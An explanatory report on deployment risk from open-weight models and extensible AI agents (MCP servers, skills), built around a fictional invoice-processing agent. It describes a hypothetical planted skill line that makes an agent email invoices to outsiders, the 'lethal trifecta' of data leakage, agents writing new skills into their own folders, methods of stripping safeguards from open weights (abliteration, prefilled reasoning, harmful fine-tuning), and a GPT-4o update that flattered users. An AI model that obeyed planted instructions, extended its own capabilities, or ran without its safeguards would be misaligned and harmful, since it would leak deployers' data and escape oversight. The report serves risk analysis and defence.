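# Open models and extensible AI agents: what they mean for deployment risk

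## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it mean to extend one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software, step by step, towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only explains what an invoice is, an agent can open an invoice, look up the supplier, enter the bill in the accounts and email a colleague if the amounts disagree.

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox, for example, so an agent needs other software to act in the world. Much of that software now comes from outsiders, who publish models, connectors and packages of instructions online for others to download and combine into agents.

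An AI agent's model picks the next step. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Many tools come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are separate programs that connect to agents through an open standard. A skill is a portable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the agent may access in the systems it works with, such as a mailbox, a ledger or a bank. Extending an agent means adding a tool, MCP server, skill or plugin that widens what it can do, usually without changing the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access.

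A fictional company of 200 people uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The company wrote a page of instructions, set the permissions and supplied the passwords, but other people made the rest of the agent.

| Part | What it does | Who made it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Supplies the general language ability | A large AI developer that published the weights | (see next row) |
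| Fine-tuned model | Chooses each step | A small consultancy that trained the base model further on old invoices | The company's server |
| Harness | Runs the loop between model and tools | Volunteers on an open-source project | The company's server |
| Accounting MCP server | Looks up suppliers and orders, enters bills | The accounting software vendor | The vendor's computers |
| Mail-and-files MCP server | Reads and sends email, opens shared folders | An independent developer | The company's server |
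| Invoice-extraction skill | Pulls amounts and dates out of PDFs | A hobbyist programmer | The company's server |
| Tax-check skill | Checks tax numbers and rates | An accountancy firm | The company's server |
| Supplier-query skill | Drafts emails about discrepancies | A pseudonymous account | The company's server |

That makes eight makers, and the company has a contract with two of them, the consultancy and the accounting vendor. The skills came from a marketplace, a public site that hosts or lists extensions. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes one marketplace, ClawHub, that hosts and reviews the skills it offers, and another, Skills.sh, that only indexes skills stored in other people's code repositories. The accounting connection is also plausible. Intuit, which makes accounting software, declares its support for the current version of MCP in *Bringing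 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### The model and its weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe them in *Beyond the Binary* as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. In practice the weights are a set of files, and who holds them matters a great deal for deployment risk.

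A hosted model stays on its developer's or another company's computers, and the customer sends text and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this a "closed model", and its definition stresses the hidden procedure between input and output. That procedure may involve pre-processing, more than one language model and post-processing, so what a customer calls "the model" may be a small pipeline.

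Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. To meet the same paper's definition, the developer must also provide the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units, or tokens, that a model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. With an open-weight model, the invoice company can process invoices without sending them to an AI provider, and the consultancy could fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on examples from the trade. The fine-tuned version is called a derivative model, and the original is its base model.

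The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the label "open source", which people often give such models, is usually inaccurate because developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. It gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. A fully open release includes the whole pipeline. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 as fully open, and DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models as open-weight.

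People disagree about what counts as "open source" AI. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires all necessary code, data and parameters under approved legal terms, but accepts sufficiently detailed information about the training data in place of the complete data. Critics object to that exception. The dispute matters to the invoice company because having the weights lets it run and change the model, but not see what went into the training at the large developer or, unless the contract provides for it, at the consultancy.

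### One invoice through the loop

Suppose a paper supplier emails an invoice for £4,180. The harness assembles the model's context, a single body of text containing the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the names and descriptions of the installed skills, and the task. The model has only this context and its weights to work from.

The model's output is a request for a tool, which the harness turns into a message like this one, here shortened:

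```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_supplier",
            "arguments": {"name": "Harrow Paper Ltd"}}}
```

The harness checks the call against the permissions, sends it to the accounting server and adds the reply, a supplier record, to the context. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The model requests the matching purchase order, which is for £3,980. On the next pass it requests an email to the purchasing manager. This cycle, which Holzbauer and colleagues call a reasoning-action loop, ends when the model produces a plain answer instead of another request.

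The model only produces text and never touches the accounts. The harness acts on that text, so it is the easiest place for a deployer to put controls. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that contains the model is the "host", and it is responsible for controlling connections, enforcing consent and security policy, and combining what different servers return. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the information it needs.

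But much is left to whoever writes the harness. The Model Context Protocol tool specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. One harness may ask the finance clerk before sending each email while another sends every email without asking, even with the same model and servers.

### How a tool's description gets into the context

An MCP server can run on the deployer's machine or elsewhere on the internet. The harness connects to it and requests a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema for the inputs the tool accepts. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a tool named `weather_current` with the description "Get current weather information for any location worldwide". The harness merges the lists from all its servers and makes the combined list available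 to the model, which chooses tools largely based on these descriptions.

So the independent developer who wrote the mail-and-files server also wrote some of the text that steers the company's agent. That text enters the same context as the company's instructions.

With a handful of tools, the harness can load every description at the start, but with hundreds this wastes tokens. In a comparison from the Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers, loading everything takes about 150,000 tokens and loading on demand takes about 2,000. To load on demand, the harness gives the model a search tool and adds full descriptions to the context only when a search returns them. A deployer then needs a log of a particular run to know what text was in the model's context during that run.

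The specification also lets a server change its list of tools after installation, and the server may notify the harness when it does. The company approved only the tools on the list when it connected the server. A server can also attach labels to a tool, for instance to mark it as read-only. These labels are hints, and harnesses must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server's author can get them wrong or lie.

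### What is in a skill

A tool typically performs one operation, while a skill describes a way of working that may use several tools. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) describes this as a distinction between atomic operations and higher-level workflows. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December, so the same skill folder can now work in many companies' agents.

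The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. The hobbyist's invoice-extraction skill might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: invoice-extraction
description: Pulls supplier, amount, tax and due date from
  PDF invoices. Use when a supplier invoice arrives.
---
1. Run scripts/extract.py on the PDF.
2. If a field is missing, see references/layouts.md.
3. Look up the supplier before entering the bill.
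4. If the bank details differ from those on file,
   stop and ask a person.
```

The agent loads the skill in three stages, and Agent Skills' *Specification* gives sizes for the first two. When the agent starts, the harness places only each installed skill's name and description in the context, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. If a task matches the description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md, ideally under 5,000 tokens. It loads the other files in the folder, here a script and a page of notes on invoice layouts, only when following the instructions requires them. An agent can therefore have many skills installed while using little of its context.

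The last stage matters for oversight because the agent can run code without loading it into the context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for filling in PDF forms, which includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. Running the script this way saves tokens, but the model and anyone who later reviews its context may never see the code.

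Most skills are prose and contain no scripts. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills they collected from Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and the code-hosting site GitHub, and in 44.1% of those from ClawHub.

### Why prose can act like a program

A skill without scripts can still cause harm. Suppose the hobbyist adds a fifth line to the file above, telling the agent to email a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The line is plain English, but the agent has a tool for sending mail and may well send the copies.

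The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain why in a March post on tool labels: language models follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. A skill's text, a tool's description and the small print of an invoice all end up in the same context, and any of them can affect the next tool call. Badhe and colleagues add that a skill affects both the model's reasoning and what the system executes, and that its author can change it without changing the model.

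A skill is less predictable than code, because a computer runs a program as written, while a model may skip a line of a skill or apply it to a case its author never had in mind. Anthropic recommends scripts for some jobs because code is repeatable. The planted fifth line might therefore fail, and so might the fourth, which tells the model to stop when the bank details differ. To guarantee that no payment goes to a new account without a person's approval, the company has to build that stop into the harness or the accounting system.

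Scripts leave less room for interpretation, and what they can reach depends on whose permissions they run with. Agents execute bundled code "with the agent's permissions" (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Skills in the Wild*). If the harness runs under an account that can open the payroll folder, `extract.py` can open it too, regardless of the skill's description. The skill format has an experimental, optional field for tools approved in advance, but support varies between products, and the field is no substitute for restricting what the script can access.

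A local MCP server similarly runs, by default, with the same privileges as the client that connects to it. A remote one cannot read the company's disk, but it receives whatever the harness sends and can use whatever access its credentials give. Web browsers confine their extensions to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, whereas Liu and colleagues list MCP servers and skills as having full code execution. A deployer can add its own sandbox, and the server or skill then runs with the sandbox's permissions.

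### Deployment risk

Deployment risk, then, is the risk of harm that depends on how a system is assembled, given access and supervised, as well as on what its model can do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe a similar idea in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. They treat the deployment environment as a separate dimension of risk, and observe that changing it can significantly alter a model's risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same.

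The MCP maintainers similarly argue that the risk of a tool, such as one that searches email, depends on what else is in the session. They borrow a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who can plant instructions in the content it reads.

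The invoice agent has all three, since it can open the company's accounts, processes documents that strangers email in, and can send mail. The mail-and-files server alone provides all three, because it reads incoming email, opens shared folders and sends messages. The accounting server, from a different maker, adds supplier and order records to the data that could leak. How much is exposed also depends on which mailbox and folders the company chose to let the agent open. If the company had not let the agent send mail, or had let it write only to colleagues, the same model with the same skills would have carried much less risk of this kind.

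Replacing the open-weight model with a hosted one would not remove the combination. The provider could enforce some rules and monitor usage, but Tse and colleagues concede that even a provider's view of downstream uses "remains narrow". The provider also doesn't control which folders the company lets the agent access.

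## How much easier has it become to build and extend an agent?

The invoice agent's three skills could not have come from a marketplace before October 2025, because the skill format did not exist. The company could have written its own instructions and scripts, but only for one harness, and few other companies could have reused them. MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, avoids much duplicated work. Connecting twenty services to five harnesses would take a hundred connectors without a shared protocol, but only twenty-five implementations if each service and each harness supports the protocol once.

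### One format, many harnesses

Anthropic's October launch of skills covered its whole product line. According to ETCentric's *Anthropic Adds Prebuilt and Custom Agent ‘Skills’ to Claude* (2025), users could build their own skills for the Claude apps, the coding agent Claude Code, and the two interfaces through which programmers build on Claude. OpenAI had already adopted skills by the time Anthropic opened the standard on 18 December, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*. TechRadar's *Anthropic takes the fight to OpenAI with enterprise AI tools* reported that Microsoft was also using them in its code editor VS Code and in GitHub. VentureBeat listed Atlassian, Figma, Stripe and Zapier among the companies with skills in Anthropic's new directory.

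The format probably spread so fast because its specification is so short. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny", readable in a few minutes, and also "quite heavily under-specified". A harness maker can support the format with little work, but has to decide many details alone.

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major harness shipped with skills by November 2026. It describes four harnesses that handle skills in broadly the same way, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They differ in which folders they scan, how they present skill descriptions and how many descriptions fit in the context.

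### How many skills there are

On 9 March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 36,109 on SkillsDirectory and 86,800 on Skills.sh. They downloaded what they could, added skills from GitHub and removed identical copies, which left 238,180. The marketplaces also listed 21,800 skills that had disappeared from their repositories.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and far higher count of 2,014,000 skills in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in a snapshot from that January. On the busiest day, 7 April, people published 33,692. But Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice, and they could copy only 767,430 of the folders. It seems safest to say that public skills numbered in the hundreds of thousands by then.

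These figures show how easy it is to publish a skill, but they are little evidence of how many agents use it or whether it is any good. The median SKILL.md file in Li and colleagues' sample is 4.8 kilobytes, less than two pages of text, and most skills have no script. Someone who knows a job well but cannot program can therefore write a skill for it, whereas most earlier ways to extend software required programming.

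### What a skill adds

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help agents by giving them 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each agent tried every task without skills and again with skills that people had chosen for that task. The skills could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answer, and a program checked each result. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

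Fifteen of the models ran in the same open-source harness, OpenHands, which makes them easy to compare. Seven of them show the range:

| Model in OpenHands | Weights | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
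| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

With skills, the six open-weight models in OpenHands gained about 21 points on average and the nine closed ones about 12. GLM 5.1 trailed GPT-5.5 by 18.8 points without skills and by 8.9 with them. Open models started lower and so had more room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model that started lowest gained the least.

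The benefit of a skill depends on its writer knowing how to do the job. Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before starting work, and all three scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Even well-chosen skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed. Long skills written as comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short or medium-length ones. Office work, the category closest to invoices, gained 12.6 points.

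A skill lengthens the model's context, and Li and colleagues did not compare skills with other text of the same length, so part of the gain could come from the model having more material to work from.

### Do skills help weaker models catch up?

*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that skills helped every model a little over 607 tasks, with no clear pattern by model strength. On a subset of 103 tasks, skills raised the scores of frontier models by 29.2 points and those of three small models by only 1.2. But a task qualified for that subset only if its skill helped stronger models at least ten points more than weak ones, which guarantees a gap of that kind.

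Their more useful finding is that in 86% of the small models' failed runs on those 103 tasks, the model broke a requirement that the skill already stated. If the invoice company's fine-tuned model is small, that is another reason not to rely on the skill's line about changed bank details. The small models' scores rose by 5 to 14 points when the much larger Kimi K3 rewrote the skills to be easier to follow.

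So skills appear to narrow the gap for large open-weight models on work that depends on knowing a procedure. The evidence is much weaker for models small enough to run on modest hardware.

In both experiments, the agent also didn't have to find the right skill among many, which is a problem in real deployments. *SkillsBench* supplied only skills relevant to the task, and Yang and colleagues gave the agent the skill directly. In a test in *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a small search model ranked skills by how closely their descriptions matched a task. Its top choice was right 70.5% of the time with five similar skills to choose from, and 53.4% with a hundred. A capable agent may well choose better than a small search model, but Dong and colleagues are probably still right to treat results with hand-picked skills as an upper bound. Their benchmark compares hand-picked skills with a whole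 installed library, but they have not yet published results.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Skills can improve a poor model only to a limited extent, so the quality of the models anyone can download also matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

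The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier measurement was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Open-weight models are therefore close behind in general ability but not clearly catching up.

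On hacking tasks the trend looks different. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's data in October, put the lag at the upper end of that range. AISI's latest test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that an open-weight model released in November performed comparably to a closed model from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

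A lag in months can make the difference sound smaller than it is. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But it did badly when AISI and its American counterpart tested its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The general index and the hacking test measure different things, but the best models can also improve a lot in three months when progress is fast.

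### Cost, and who is using open-weight models

Open-weight models appeal to deployers mostly because of price. Anyone who runs one pays for computing, but often pays the developer nothing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow, and say open models cost a fraction of what closed ones do. They add that nobody did much economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025.

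A deployer doesn't need the hardware either, because hosting companies rent out open-weight models. One such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months more recent.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the companies' figures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved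 and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere had built its flagship coding model on a Chinese base model, and this became public only when an outside developer identified the base model.

The committees chose these three companies, so their experience can't show how common such use is. Sales figures can't show it either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the companies' motives as low cost, easy customisation and good performance. The committees regard the trend as a security risk but concede that US developers had not offered an alternative as attractive on price, performance and flexibility. Amazon released Ergo's weights eleven days after the report came out, and it's too early to say whether Ergo will change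 that.

### Changing the model and keeping the rest

Cheap models and shared extensions make each other more useful because a deployer can replace one without rebuilding the other. If a better open-weight model comes out next month, the invoice company can switch to it and keep its three skills and two servers. The hobbyist's extraction skill can likewise be used with any model.

DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take six months. A model that a company has fine-tuned is also harder to replace, because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model.

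A skill that loads in every harness may not work equally well in each. With the same skills, Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of tasks in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar drop outside Anthropic's harness, while GPT-5.5 did about as well in OpenHands as in OpenAI's. A deployer who changes the model or the harness should test the combination again.

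Extensions let an agent do more whether its model is open or closed, and the highest score in *SkillsBench* belongs to a closed model with skills. The invoice company could have connected the same servers and skills to a hosted model. Besides privacy and fine-tuning, open weights let the company run the model for the cost of computing, and keep running it even if the developer changes its terms for later versions. Combining open weights with extensions matters most for a deployer with a modest target. In OpenHands, GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4% of tasks, more than GPT-5.5 did without them. For some work, then, a free folder of instructions can make up for a weaker model.

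### Agents that add their own skills

So far, a person has decided what to install. That person may not be the one using the agent. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that administrators of business accounts could push a skill to every user in their organisation. Agents already choose which installed skill to load. Yang and colleagues had models revise their own skills over five rounds, using the record of what had gone wrong in the previous round.

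There is little evidence about agents fetching strangers' skills from the internet and installing them. Holzbauer and colleagues mention only that agents might come across skills on their own, for instance on Moltbook, a discussion site for bots. It is technically possible, though, because the harness scans its skill folders whenever a session starts. An agent that can download files and write to one of those folders can give itself a new skill for the next session. The invoice agent could do this if the company's permissions allowed it, and a company that had thought only about mailboxes and ledgers might well have left the skill folder writable.

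## What oversight is lost when a model's weights can be downloaded?

The large developer that published the invoice company's base model probably does not know the company exists. The consultancy downloaded and fine-tuned the weights without contacting the developer. If the company had chosen a hosted model, every request would have gone through the provider's computers, and the provider could have inspected requests, refused them or cut the company off.

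*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls a provider has while it keeps a model's weights private. The provider can identify its customers, monitor for misuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, enforce a usage policy, and correct or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, each control either disappears or passes to whoever runs the model.

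| Provider's control | If the deployer runs the weights | If a hosting company runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Disappears | Passes to the hosting company |
| Watch for misuse | Passes to the deployer | Passes to the hosting company; the deployer can also keep logs |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Passes to the deployer | Passes to both |
| Correct the model | The developer can offer a new version; the deployer decides whether to install it | The hosting company decides which version to run |
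| Suspend an account | Disappears | Passes to the hosting company |
| Withdraw the model | Disappears | The hosting company can stop offering it, but other copies remain |

Controls that pass to the deployer work only if the deployer maintains them. The invoice company has good reason to keep logs and filters running because it wants its agent to work as intended. A criminal who downloads the same weights is also responsible for those controls, and won't report their own misuse.

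A company that hosts an open model can monitor its use much as the provider of a closed model can, because it has customer accounts and handles every request. But it may choose to check very little, and a customer it bans can rent the same model from another host or download it.

### Accounts, monitoring and filters

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded model. A determined customer can evidently still hide from a hosted provider for some time. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from leading American models.

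Filters are separate programs that inspect text entering or leaving the model. A developer can publish them alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends them, because they help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other developers can build them into products. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted provider can add a watermark to AI-generated text or images before sending them out, but a person with the weights can skip that step or remove a watermark that the developer trained into the model.

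When a provider learns of a weakness in a model it hosts, it can fix the problem for all its customers at once. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around the cyber safeguards of its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The developer of an open model can collect the same kind of reports, but can only put the fix in its next release.

### Why a developer cannot recall an open model

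In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could publish a better version and urge people to switch, but it couldn't change or delete the copies they already have. The weights are ordinary files that run without any connection to OpenAI, which has no reliable list of the people to warn.

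The developer still has some influence. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix works only if deployers adopt it. The invoice company would also need the consultancy to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base model, which might never happen if the contract had ended. Many applications can share one base model, so a single uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

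The developer's best chance to catch a flaw is therefore before release. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, by its own account, held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety evaluation and strengthen the safeguards.

### Why safeguards in the weights come off

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests. By then, the model has learned a great deal from general training, including things that could do harm. Refusal training changes how the model responds without erasing much of what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls such a change a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone with the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it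 complies. Another method, abliteration, finds the refusal behaviour inside the model and edits the weights to remove it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data had this effect. The consultancy's training on old invoices could have done the same, and neither the consultancy nor the company would know unless someone tested for it.

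Some closed-model providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used such services. The provider can inspect the training examples and shut down the resulting model, but nobody can do that for the altered models already in circulation. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk at the end of 2025, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" would turn up some 7,000 models that people had deliberately altered to have no safeguards.

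### Where the "few thousand dollars" comes from

The House committees write that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model. This figure almost certainly comes from an experiment by Anthropic. Shortly before giving it, the committees refer to a September 2026 report by an unnamed American developer that compared the model's hacking ability with that of Mythos Preview. That description fits *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September.

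Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 GPU hours (hours on a single AI processor) to alter the model, which cost roughly $4,400. They estimated that a team that had done this before would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90% for the original, and answered science questions no less accurately.

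They also tried three ways of getting GLM-5.3 to carry out an attack in a simulated world, with 50 attempts at each variant:

| Method | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Could a customer try it on Claude through Anthropic's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that the attack is a security exercise | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92% | No |
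| Abliteration | 100% | No |

Only the first row compares the two models on equal terms, and it mostly reflects how well each developer trained its model to refuse. The other two rows show what changes when the user controls the software and the weights.

The $4,400 covers computing but not staff time or the cost of running GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre hardware. Most people who want an unrestricted copy can spend less, because modified versions that someone else had paid to make appeared online within days of the release.

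Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells competing models and keeps its own weights closed. But the general finding doesn't depend on Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it possibly more robust against manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

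### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training

Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive this kind of alteration. Attempts to add tamper resistance after a model's main training have had poor results. In his talk, Casper said the best methods withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute says dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo them.

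O'Brien and colleagues, from the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the content of the training data. A program flagged the 8% to 9% of documents that used at least two terms from a list drawn from research papers relevant to biological weapons. For one model, they removed every flagged document. For another, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

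The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology, to avoid handling real weapons information. The filtered models knew much less of this biology than the unfiltered one but did about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training.

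Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the defences added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This result may matter more to honest deployers, who fine-tune without meaning to remove a safeguard.

The method has serious limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply continue training. They suspect that good training text would be harder to get than computing power, because the documents and test questions they used cost their makers more than $200,000. The models were also small, less capable than others of their size, and not trained to follow instructions, as an agent's model must be.

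The most awkward limit of filtering for agents is that a model can use information it never learned. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did well, so an agent with a search tool might look up what the filter had removed. One of the defences added after training helped with this problem, but no combination they tried withstood further training and supplied text together. However, they point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model.

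Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a stronger coding agent and also got a model very good at finding security flaws.

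Evidence from larger models is mixed. OpenAI reported that versions of gpt-oss it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a case of developers adopting such techniques. But Casper and colleagues cite a study that found data filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Results are also hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks and measures. The benchmark *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. For now, a deployer or regulator should probably assume that a capable person can remove any safeguard in a downloaded model, and treat tamper resistance as a way to make removal harder.

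### What the deployer gains

The invoice company loses outside supervision but gains much more control over its data and monitoring. It can keep its suppliers' bank details on its own server, log everything that enters and leaves the model, and keep the logs as long as it likes. It can also add checks that no general provider would think of, such as an alert whenever a supplier's account number changes.

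Open weights also allow more thorough testing. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open models, because testers can measure how dangerous a model becomes after someone alters it. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check a developer's claims, and that some research into a model's internal workings is impossible without the weights. Testers still learn most about a model by running it, since they can't simply read its behavior from the weights.

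Holding the files also lets the company freeze a version. If it tests the agent in January and changes nothing, it will be running the same model in June. A customer of a hosted model has less control over when the model changes. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update was good oversight, but users had not chosen to receive the update. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, but the provider decides when to retire them.

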